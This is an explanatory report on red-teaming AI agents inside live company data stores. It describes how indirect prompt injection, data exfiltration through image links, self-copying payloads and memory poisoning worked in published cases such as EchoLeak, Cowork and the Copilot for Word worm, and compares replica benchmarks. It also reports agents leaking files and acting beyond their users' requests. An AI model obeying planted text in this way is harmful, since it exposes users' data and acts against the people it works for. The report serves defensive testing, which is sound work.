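# Red-teaming AI agents inside live enterprise data stores without causing collateral damage

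## What is red-teaming an AI agent inside a live data store?

To red-team an AI agent inside a live data store, security testers place hostile text among the documents, emails or chat messages that a company's employees are using, then watch whether the company's agent acts on it. An agent is an AI system that reads data and takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending email. The live store is the shared files, mail, chat and records that the agent reads. Testers can also work in a replica, a separate environment that resembles the live store but has no real users.

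Agents of this kind are now ordinary office software. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, cites Microsoft data showing that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with tools that require little or no programming. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), earlier systems mostly answered questions, while current ones open email, pull customer records, run code and act across dozens of connected systems. Their mistakes can therefore include actions, such as sending an email, that an employee can't simply ignore as they could a wrong answer.

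### From request to answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, is a convenient example because Microsoft publishes a description of how it works. Suppose an employee asks it to summarise this quarter's travel spending. Before sending the request to the language model, Copilot searches the company's own data for relevant material and adds it to what the model will read. Microsoft calls this step grounding, and the general term is retrieval.

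Retrieval depends on an index, a searchable map of the store. Microsoft indexes both the words in a text and its meaning. To capture meaning, software turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search then finds documents whose vectors are close to the request's. A file can therefore come up without sharing any keywords with the request, so a tester cannot list in advance every request that will bring it up.

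Microsoft creates an index for each tenant, which is one customer's separate space inside a shared cloud service. The tenant index covers text files on the organisation's shared sites, and each user has a narrower index that covers their mailbox. Companies can also use connectors to add data from outside systems.

An index of a whole organisation would be dangerous without a permission check. Copilot gives users results only from content they could already open, and Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* states that the company's security controls apply to every request. If the travel figures are in a folder the employee can't open, Copilot will not use them to answer her. But the check relies on permissions being set correctly, and John reports that staff can often open much more than their employer intended, because someone once shared a site with everybody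 or because nobody has checked a group's access for years. The check also establishes only whether the user may read a file, not who wrote the text in it or why.

The retrieved text then goes into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the employee's request. The model writes a response, Copilot consults the index again for post-processing, and the employee gets her summary. Copilot also stores the exchange in her chat history.

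An agent can also act. Its model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as open a file or send a message. The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) models this loop with 20 office scenarios, including scheduling, file access and email. An agent can complete each one with three tool calls, and the experimenters put hostile text into a tool's output. Because a request can involve several tool calls, hostile text can enter at more than one step. Wherever it enters, it lands in the same context as the system prompt and the user's task.

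### Why a document can steer a model

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to how language models work. A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers may label one stretch as instructions and another as data, but the model receives both in a single stream of text. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him, and the model may treat that line as an instruction.

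SQL injection, a problem in older software, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never read the input as a command. David C argues that models may never get an equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish commands from input. He prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can trick into using them.

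Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The hostile text is the payload, and any file, email, message or record that carries one is a planted document. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a typical indirect case as an exchange between a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker plants the text beforehand and need not be present when the agent finds it while doing the user's task. The trigger is the ordinary request that leads the agent to the planted document. Here it would be the request about travel spending, and the employee who types it doesn't know that it triggers an attack.

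The attacker only needs somewhere to write. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records among the possible places. Many companies restrict their agents to approved sites, but *IPI-proxy* (2026) points out that this does not help once an attacker can write to a wiki page or comment field on one of them.

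What a payload can do depends on the agent's tools and on which user triggers it. According to Microsoft, the two main possible results are that data leaves the company or that the agent does something its user never intended, such as sending phishing links to colleagues from the user's own account. Because the agent works with the user's permissions, the same planted file can do much more harm when the finance director triggers it than when a trainee does. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, so one that merely changes the wording of a summary would not qualify.

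Attack success rates have fallen. The *Systematic Survey* cites earlier benchmarks in which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models. In a more recent test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 2.8% against its Fable 5 and 2.0% against its Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. David C's warning is less alarming in practice given these results, but it still holds, because a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that an attack will be blocked. Public benchmarks also don't cover the index, tools and years of accumulated permissions that a company's agent works with, so the company has good reason to test its own agent. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*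 (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as recently as December 2026, researchers disclosed three flaws, since patched, that let attackers use an unread email to steal data through Copilot.

### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and regression tests

People who work on AI often use "red-teaming" for any attempt to make a system misbehave. Security testers distinguish more finely between types of test, and the type affects how much risk is justified in a live store.

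NIST, the US standards institute, defined penetration testing in a 2008 guide as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The tester looks for a weakness and proves it by exploiting it. With an agent, the tester might check whether a file on the finance site can make it send figures to an outsider. NIST warns that penetration tests use real attacks against production systems and data, and can damage those systems. Experienced testers can reduce the risk, but it "can never be fully eliminated".

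A red-team exercise has a wider target. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulation, under real-world conditions, of an adversary's attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. ATO Pathways, a site that reproduces NIST's security controls, adds that these exercises examine how well the organisation can defend itself and may include contacting staff by email or telephone. The exercise therefore also covers what happens after the agent's mistake, such as whether anyone notices the odd message and how long the security team takes to find the file. Testers cannot learn this without real staff and working monitoring.

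A regression test checks that a change to software has not broken something that used to work. NASA's *SWE-191* requires project managers to run such tests, partly to show that changes have not produced a security vulnerability. RAMPART, an open-source framework Microsoft released in May 2026, applies the idea to agents. When a red team finds an injection that works, engineers can turn it into an automated test that runs every time they change the agent.

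Models are probabilistic, so an agent may resist a payload in one run and follow it in the next. RAMPART therefore allows repeated trials, with a rule such as "this action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs". An agent that follows a payload once in 50 tries on average will pass a single trial 98% of the time, and even 50 trials will miss the fault more than a third of the time. Engineers can run thousands of trials overnight in a replica without affecting anyone else, but further trials in a live store keep the payload within colleagues' reach for longer.

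Planting a document in a live store is closest to a penetration test. It becomes a red-team exercise when the testers also want to see how staff and defenders respond. There is little reason to run automated regression tests in a live store.

### Hostile text in a place where colleagues work

In a conventional penetration test, the tester launches an exploit at a chosen machine and can hold back the next one. NIST notes that testers can design a test to stop at the point where further action would cause damage. Testers lose much of that control when they plant text in a data store, because the text has no effect until the agent retrieves it, and anyone's request can trigger that. Once the file is in place, the testers no longer decide when the attack runs, against whom, or with whose permissions.

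A phishing simulation is a closer comparison, because it also puts a lure in front of employees. But its testers choose who receives the lure, whereas an index may serve a planted file to anyone with permission to open it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) warns that a single poisoned document can affect every user whose query retrieves it. A document planted for a test carries the same risk.

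In a hypothetical firm, testers plant one file in a finance site that 300 staff can read. The staff send the firm's agent a total of 40 related requests a day, each with a 5% chance of retrieving the file. On average, two staff requests a day therefore bring the planted text into the agent's context, in addition to any retrievals the testers trigger themselves. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one retrieving the file on a given day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. That chance passes 50% at the fourteenth request, which falls within the first three hours if requests are spread evenly over an eight-hour day.

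A real firm's figures could be quite different. With a retrieval chance of 0.5% instead of 5%, the daily probability falls to about 18%. The agent may also retrieve the file without obeying it, so most of these colleagues may get a normal answer. But the firm planted the file because it does not know how often its agent will obey.

Harm can arise in five ways. The most obvious is that people outside the test are exposed to its content. An accountant at the fictional firm might ask about travel costs and get a summary that the payload has distorted, or her agent might send a message she never asked for. Even a payload that fails may appear as a strange paragraph in a budget paper.

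Cleanup can fail even after the testers delete the file, because the accountant's summary is still in her chat history and in the report she pasted it into. These are derived copies, meaning material made from planted content that still contains some of it. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Copilot copied hidden instructions from one Word document into the next. Testers can include a unique, harmless string as a marker and search for it afterwards, but a summary in fresh words may well leave it out.

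A data store and its index do not always change at the same moment, and the gap between the two changes is the indexing delay. If testers query the agent before a planted file is indexed, they will record a pass for an agent that never had the file in its context. After they delete the file, it may still be retrievable through the index. The planted file can affect colleagues throughout the exposure window, the time during which an agent working for anyone could retrieve it. This window may not match the dates in the test plan.

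The people affected by the test may not have agreed to it. The firm's head of security may have signed the rules of engagement, the written terms that set out what testers are allowed to do, where and when they can do it, and how they must stop. But the 300 readers of the finance site have not, and finding out which of them retrieved the file may mean looking through records of what they asked.

The test can also cross a tenant boundary. For example, an outside auditor with access to the finance site might download the folder and save it in her own firm's workspace. The payload would then be in another company's tenant, where the testers have no permission to run a test and no way to delete the file.

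## What have real prompt injection cases shown about how planted text travels?

Nearly all the well-documented cases come from security researchers who attacked a product, told its vendor, and then published their findings. Their reports are still useful to testers because they show where the hostile text got in, what the victim had to do, and where the data or the text ended up.

### An email that needs no click

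EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Security demonstrated it. The employee who received the email did not have to click on anything. The attack began when she asked Copilot an ordinary question to which the email seemed relevant. Copilot retrieved the email from her mailbox, read it alongside her company's data, picked out something sensitive as the email instructed, and put it into the address of an image in its answer. Her browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

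The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and past browser rules about where images may come from. It also got Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources. In a live store, testers may therefore get no report if they rely on an affected colleague to notice the planted document in the citations.

Ravia's team also wrote the email to cover a range of everyday personnel topics, so that many different questions would bring it up. Competent attackers want that breadth, so a test that imitates them more closely is likely to reach more bystanders, including the tester's colleagues.

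Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. SC Media reported that Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users didn't need to do anything further.

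The discoverers' accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, but *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, a page from the same Aim Labs team, says that companies could tell Copilot to ignore external email. Testers should check that setting first, since it determines whether an outside email can reach the agent.

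A tester may only need to deliver the email, because the mailbox owner's next question to the agent can trigger it. A mailbox is indexed for fewer people than a shared site, so an email to one volunteer exposes fewer people than a file in a finance folder, as long as the volunteer doesn't forward it.

### A link instead of a document

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), made public in June 2026, is a borderline case because the attacker planted nothing in the data store. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) explains how his team at the security firm Varonis put the hostile text in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot's enterprise search treated the text as a request she had typed and could then search her mail, calendar and files. In the demonstration, it sent the title of an email, which contained a security code, to the attacker's server.

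Microsoft rated the flaw critical. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, the company had already fully mitigated it and customers did not need to do anything. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the work as a research demonstration and says there were no reports of active exploitation.

A company can test for this kind of attack by sending the link to recipients the testers choose, as in a phishing simulation. Nothing has to go in a shared folder, so there is no good reason to accept the risks of a planted document.

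The timing of the leak is still relevant to planted documents. The data left while Copilot was writing its answer, before a safeguard had made the output harmless. A tester who read only the finished answer could have recorded a pass even though the data had leaked. Testers need to record the system's outgoing requests as well as what the agent wrote.

### When the victim is whoever asks

In an early example from August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor reported that an attacker could post a message in a public Slack channel and use it to steal information from a private channel the attacker couldn't read. When a colleague with access to the private channel asked Slack's AI assistant about something in it, the assistant would also retrieve the attacker's message and produce a link containing the private information. The colleague had to click the link for the attack to work. Slack released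 a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attacker didn't need to send that colleague anything. In a shared store, the victim may be whoever asks the right question.

Text planted in a workspace can also mislead an agent about who wrote a message. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (July 2026) connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Slack workspace. An ordinary member posted a message whose body contained text that the model took for a second message, from the channel's administrator. When a user asked for a summary of the channel, the agent attributed the invented content to the administrator, though nothing left the workspace. The researchers also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email.

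Most injections work because a model mistakes data for an instruction, but here the model mistook one kind of data for another. Slack supplies the author's name and any member can write the message body, but the model receives both as text and can fail to tell where one ends and the other begins. The agent still does what its user asked, but with false information. Choi and colleagues count this as indirect prompt injection even though the planted text need not contain any instruction.

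Defences that look for instructions do poorly against planted text that contains none. In the researchers' tests of strong agent defences, attacks that relied on instructions succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, while the new attacks, which do not, succeeded up to 50% of the time. An agent can therefore pass every test that uses planted instructions and still be vulnerable to the new attacks. The researchers reported their findings to four vendors, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged them.

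If testers repeat the Slack experiment in a live workspace using a real administrator's name, colleagues who ask for a summary may read invented remarks attributed to her. She is then a bystander affected by the test too, even though she never triggered it and may never see the summary.

### How data can leave without anyone sending it

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works across a user's files, mail and messages with that user's permissions. In May 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, highlighted a Cowork attack and said that stopping agents from leaking data remains the biggest challenge in designing them.

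PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that starts with a skill file, which gives the agent instructions for a particular kind of task. The victim finds the file online and uploads it to Cowork, unaware that it contains a payload. Later she asks Cowork to review what she worked on that week. The agent collects links to her files, which let anyone who has them download the files, and puts the links in a Teams message to her. When she opens the message, it loads an image from an outside site, and the request for that image sends the links to the attacker.

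According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork requests permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, but it skipped this step when the recipient was the user herself. Opening the message was enough to release the data, though the designers presumably saw little danger in a note to oneself. Her activity view did not show the malicious content. Testers should check which actions trigger an approval prompt before relying on one to contain a payload.

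The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, though the payload took up only five lines of an 81-line file. Five trials is a small sample, and an injection that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. The skill file also gave the attacker an advantage, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill but treat a budget report as information. The trials therefore don't establish how often an injection in an ordinary shared document would succeed, although PromptArmor argues that the attack does not depend on where the injection comes from.

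The cases suggest that a more capable model can cause more damage once an injection has worked. When Cowork was set to choose automatically between two Claude models, the agent leaked files from the usual locations. When PromptArmor selected the stronger model, Opus 4.7, the agent searched more thoroughly and also leaked every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions.

Cowork users can also schedule a request, such as a weekly review, to run repeatedly. A planted document can then take effect on a weekend when nobody is watching, and again the following week. An estimate of exposure based on the questions staff type will leave out these runs.

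PromptArmor's published account attributed the attack to the product's design and advised companies to cut back excessive permissions. Administrators could also block downloads from chosen sites, but users would then be unable to print or sync files from those sites, or open them in Word and Excel. PromptArmor treated a separate Cowork flaw as a vulnerability and reported it on 24 June, and a mitigation was in place by 19 August. Pressing the stop button did not stop that attack, so red teams whose rules of engagement rely on such a button need a second way to cut the agent off.

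Data can also leave by a path that the company doesn't monitor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature look for sensitive material in a connected Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. The AI service sent the data, so the transfer might not appear in the user's browser history or in the records of the company's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. A tester who monitors only the company's computers could miss a successful attack like this.

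### Text that copies itself

In EchoLeak and the Cowork attack, data moves but the hostile text stays where the attacker or victim put it. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated that the text can move too. In the example from his blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised and uses it as a source for a financial report in Copilot for Word. Instructions hidden in the analysis make Copilot alter her figures and copy the same instructions into her report. A colleague later uses the report as a source, and the process repeats.

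In Måløy's demonstration, the payload halved the financial figures, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The victim doesn't need to attach the hostile file, because Copilot can find it while searching her personal file storage, OneDrive, for relevant material. The payload kept spreading after the original file was gone. Måløy calls this a worm, meaning malicious software that copies itself from place to place, and credits earlier researchers with a similar result in email assistants. Willison had seen plenty of hidden text before, but none designed to copy itself.

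The text still spreads only when people reuse the documents that contain it. As an invented example, suppose that colleagues use each affected document as a source for three new ones on average, and that Copilot copies the instructions 20% of the time. Each affected document then leads to an average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 new ones, and the expected total, including the planted file, is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the copying rate is above one in three, each affected document leads to more than one new one on average, and the expected total keeps growing for as long as people reuse the documents. A template or a quarterly report is therefore a much worse place for such a test than a file that nobody reuses.

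Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A new editing feature went live in April and blocked his original wording, but on the day he verified the block, he got a different version through. Microsoft tried a second fix on 14 July by upgrading the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, he reproduced the attack on the newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his report, and withheld the payload. No robust mitigation covered the whole class of attack at that point.

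Passing a test with one payload is therefore evidence that an agent resists that payload, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a different wording. Deleting the planted document may leave working copies of the attack in other people's files. Testers can avoid payloads with instructions to make copies, but finding every derived copy is harder.

### Text that stays in memory

Many assistants now save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style or a project name, and use them in later conversations. Hostile text that gets into this memory can influence answers long after the user closes the document it came from.

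The best evidence of real-world attempts comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in people's assistants. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Each button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of examining links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making such links were already available.

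These figures count attempts, not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved what they were told. Microsoft found that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The method resembles SearchLeak more than a planted document, because the text arrives through a link as though the user had typed it.

Content an assistant reads can also get into its memory. According to iTnews, Måløy disclosed in June 2026 that a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary. The memory persisted across sessions until the user deleted it. Microsoft fixed this for every tenant without customers having to do anything. Måløy also found three ways hidden instructions in external emails could manipulate Copilot in Outlook. Microsoft's fix for those works only if the customer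 has switched on a label for external senders, so two companies using the same product may get different test results.

Planted text can also have a delayed effect. In a hypothetical scenario that Microsoft wrote to illustrate the risk, a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's content to its memory. Microsoft based the scenario on reports from Måløy, Gal Zror and Johann Rehberger, and credits Rehberger as the first finder. Rehberger's account, Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, covers such delayed actions and memories that kept leaking data. Microsoft has since patched those flaws.

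Getting planted text into an agent's memory may be the hard part. *Bad Memory in Agents* tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep their memory in files. Untrusted outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite those files. Payloads already in the files reliably affected both current and later sessions, though success varied widely between models and goals. A tester who stops after the agent's first answer could miss the rare payload that gets into memory and affects later sessions. Copilot records memory updates in a company's audit logs, so testers can check for changes there.

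### What published cases can and cannot tell a tester

Researchers publish the attacks that work. We don't know how many emails Ravia's team sent before one succeeded, or how many other researchers tried the same products and gave up. The published cases therefore prove that an attack route existed in a particular product on a particular date, but we can't use them to estimate how often attacks succeed.

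Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on 12 months of its internal red team's exercises against deployed agents and adds seven kinds of failure to a list from April 2025. An agent can take harmful instructions from a third-party component or from the protocol that connects it to outside tools. An attacker can quietly redirect an agent's goal, or use one compromised agent to claim false permissions from another. Hostile instructions can appear in the images and windows that a screen-reading agent looks at, and material introduced early in a long session can bias what the agent does later. Finally, an agent can reveal its own tools and internal rules, which helps an attacker plan the next step.

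The red-team exercises support the pattern in the public cases. Injection through outside content was the most reliable way in, and the red team often combined it with memory poisoning. The team exploited the human approval step more consistently than any other weakness, sometimes by wearing users down with requests and sometimes by splitting a harmful action into parts that looked harmless. But Microsoft describes these frequencies with words such as "high" and gives no counts. A red team also deliberately looks for weaknesses, so its success rate would not predict how often a typical company comes under attack.

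Vendors' statements that they know of no victims deserve some weight, since a cloud provider can search records that its customers never see. They are weaker evidence when an attack hides its source, as EchoLeak did, or leaves little trace at the customer's end, as ShadowLeak did. But the absence of known victims doesn't prove that thefts went undetected. A company considering planting a file can use its own search logs to estimate roughly how many employees will come across it. It has no comparable figure for how likely a real attacker is to try the same thing, so it has to justify a live test by what it would learn about its own agent.

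## Why test in the live store when a copy could be used?

An attack on a replica doesn't affect real people. If a payload makes the agent email the payroll file to an outsider, the file is fake and the email goes to a test account. The testers can also reset the replica and repeat the attack as often as they need. A live test is worth running only if it offers something a replica can't, and for many of the questions companies ask about their agents, a replica works as well.

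### The case for a replica

In documentation from December 2025, Microsoft recommended that all developers run red-team exercises in a "purple environment", a non-production environment with production-like resources. The agent would run much as it does for employees, but the mailbox and files it used wouldn't belong to a real person.

Microsoft's testing tool, the AI Red Teaming Agent, also replaces the data and tools. It works on agents built with Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. To test for indirect prompt injection, it gives the agent an ordinary request from an invented user and inserts an attack into the output of a mock tool, such as an email search. Software then checks whether the agent did anything unsafe and reports the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that worked. When the agent runs on Foundry, the service doesn't log the harmful text or store the conversations,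 which in a live store would be derived copies that somebody has to find.

Microsoft acknowledged several limits. The tool's synthetic data did not represent real-world data. Its mock tools could return invented records but could not imitate a real tool's behaviour, so they would not reliably show whether a mail service asks for approval before sending. The tests for leaks and prohibited actions were in English only and lasted a single turn, and the leak tests did not cover the agent's memory. The tool did not support agents built outside Foundry. An AI model judged the results, so Microsoft advised users to check them for false positives before acting.

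Microsoft may have removed some of these limits since. In June 2026, its *AI Red Teaming Agent* page still presented the tool as a way to catch problems before deployment. The same month, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* identified gaps in PyRIT, the open-source toolkit that the tool is built on, including weak tracking of an agent's state and of its behaviour over long periods. A test that uses PyRIT could therefore miss a payload that saves a false memory and takes effect days later.

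### What simulated workplaces have found

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger replica in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, simulating more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and PayPal, across 14 areas of work. Each simulated service gives the agent tools with the same names, descriptions and inputs as the real ones. Before a test, the platform fills the accounts with data for an invented user, such as a history of personal email. It then plants the attack, gives the agent an ordinary task and inspects the services afterwards. If the attacker wanted money, a program looks for the payment in the simulated PayPal account instead of relying on the agent's report, because some agents carried out a harmful action first and refused it afterwards. Testers can also restore a service to any earlier state, so the payload does not remain after the test.

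The researchers ran 1,998 tasks in which an outsider planted the attack. Average attack success rates ranged from 17.7% against OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, running GPT-5.5, to 55.7% against Google's Agent Development Kit running Gemini 3 Pro. (The paper's text names Claude Code, at 25.2%, as the most robust agent, but OpenClaw's rate is lower in the paper's own results.) Attacks against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 succeeded far more often than its average in office workflow, at 42.4%, and this is the area closest to what a company's assistant does.

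The software around the model made a large difference. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw. A replica that runs the same model in different software could therefore mislead the company. The payload's location also mattered. Against GPT-5.4, payloads in skill files succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for payloads in the emails, documents and other outside material that the agent read. Testing with a poisoned skill file is therefore a poor substitute for testing with a planted document.

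The platform was expensive to build. Chen and colleagues report that it took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus about $120,000 in AI services. The platform is open source, so a company can reuse it, but it would still have to add its own connectors, settings and documents.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) concentrates on attacks that are harder for an agent to recognise. Its 215 scenarios use mock versions of 24 business services, and the attacks exploit whatever the user left vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to email a summary to an account's owner, and a note planted in the customer record would supply a different address. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new payload for each run, with up to five attempts, and also judged the results. With no added defence, attacks succeeded at least partly in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against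 Gemini 3 Flash.

The wording of the request mattered too. When the user set an explicit limit, such as updating only a description, attacks that tried to expand the task succeeded no more than 2% of the time against any model. Testers tend to write careful requests, so an agent may look safer in a replica than it would be with a hurried employee.

Dingeto and Leeney call their rates an upper bound because they kept only scenarios in which an attack had already worked, at least partly, against Haiku 4.5. They started with 1,731 candidates and ended with 215. Attacks on Haiku succeeded in 79.5% of the final set, or about 171 scenarios. If every discarded candidate had failed again, the rate across the whole pool would be about 10%. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages.

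They also made a comparison that would be hard to make in a live store. They ran the same payloads against three models with and without a filter they had trained, and the filter cut the success rate from about 87% to about 11%. They work for the software company StackOne and have an interest in the filter doing well. Still, a company that wants to know whether a defence works needs this kind of paired test, and it needs somewhere to run the attacks with the defence turned off.

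*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

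Dziemian and colleagues also call their rates an upper bound. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. The organisers also had vendors' filters switched off. But the rates count every failed draft, which lowers them. Against Opus 4.5, 99.5% of attempts failed, yet participants eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The second figure is more relevant to a company that expects a patient attacker.

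The rates from these studies run from 0.5% to 81%, partly because the studies count different things. The competition divided successes by all attempts. AgentRedBench used scenarios that had already produced a success, and Chen and colleagues used attacks that had already worked against another agent. Vendors have also released newer models since then. None of these percentages is a good estimate for a particular company's agent, but the company can use the same methods to estimate its own rate.

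### What a copy leaves out

The competition and AgentRedBench both put the payload in text that the agent would receive during its task. In a company's store, the agent first has to find the planted document among everything else. The chance that a request leads to harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(the agent retrieves the document) × P(the agent obeys it once retrieved)

and a replica mainly measures the second factor.

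Suppose an agent reads the ten passages that best match a request about travel costs. A small replica might have only eight passages on the subject, including the planted one, so the agent would always read it. The live store might have 600. If the planted passage matches no better than the rest, the agent would read it 10 times out of 600, or 1.7% of the time. If the agent obeys 30% of the payloads it reads, the attack would succeed 30% of the time in the replica and 0.5% of the time in the live store. An attacker who writes the passage to match many questions, as Ravia's team did for EchoLeak, would succeed more often, but testers need the real documents to measure how much more often.

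If the company copied its real documents into the replica, it would have a second set of its most sensitive files, which would need as much protection as the first. Replacing the names and figures would make the copy safer, but it would also change the indexed text and possibly the ranking of search results.

Permissions are just as awkward to copy. A replica based on the company's access policy has the permissions the company meant to grant, but the real ones also include years of accidental oversharing. To reproduce them, the company would have to copy every group, sharing link and exception, along with accounts for the people they apply to. The replica would also need the same settings, because some protections, such as Microsoft's fix for Outlook, depend on what the customer has switched on.

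In *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, Barradell-Johns (2025) of the security firm Pen Test Partners describes a red-team exercise on a client's live system. SharePoint is Microsoft's service for sharing files within an organisation. The testers found a file with a name like "Passwords.txt" beside an encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information. Their account had a restricted permission that normally lets a user view a file in the browser but not download it, but SharePoint blocked every way of opening this one. The testers then asked the Copilot agent for the file, and it printed the contents, including passwords that opened the spreadsheet.

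At the time of writing, Barradell-Johns was still investigating exactly how the client had blocked the file. A team building a replica would have had little reason to include a combination of settings it didn't know about. Once the testers had seen the problem in the live store, they could study it in a laboratory, where they found other odd interactions with the same permission.

The exercise also revealed a gap in monitoring. When the testers used the agent to read a file, the access didn't appear in SharePoint's ordinary list of recent viewers, and they confirmed this in a test environment. Separate administrator tools could track it, but Barradell-Johns found that even mature organisations monitored little about their agents apart from their cost. Testing on a copy can't show whether anyone in the company reads the logs, even if it shows that the access was recorded.

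This case is good evidence that live stores can contain such surprises. We can't tell from it how often they do, because it is a single case reported by the firm that did the work. The testers found the problem by asking questions from a user's account, without planting a payload that a colleague could retrieve. The remaining risk was that outsiders had now read the client's real passwords, which the client would presumably want to change.

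### Nobody has measured the gap

None of the studies described here ran one agent against the same payloads in a replica and in production and compared the results, which would be the obvious way to settle the argument. Chen and colleagues argue that their findings carry over to real systems because their tools match the real ones. That is a good reason to expect similar behaviour, but a company can't use it to work out how large an error to allow for.

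The closest evidence comes from the competition. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in its coding scenarios, which used material from real sessions with coding tools. They succeeded 4.8% of the time in scenarios where agents used tools for work such as finance or healthcare, often with an AI model simulating the tools' output. Dziemian and colleagues tentatively suggest that the coding rate was lower because the realistic material looked more like what the models had seen in safety training. If so, testing in an artificial replica would overstate the danger. But coding differs from other work in many ways, and participants didn't spread their efforts evenly, so realism may explain little of the difference.

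The competition's organisers found that attacks that had worked once did not always work again on the same model. Measuring an attack's success rate therefore takes repeated trials, which are safer in a replica. Better reasons for a live test are that some facts about the company exist only in the live store, and that regulators require certain firms to test their live systems.

### A laboratory with real people

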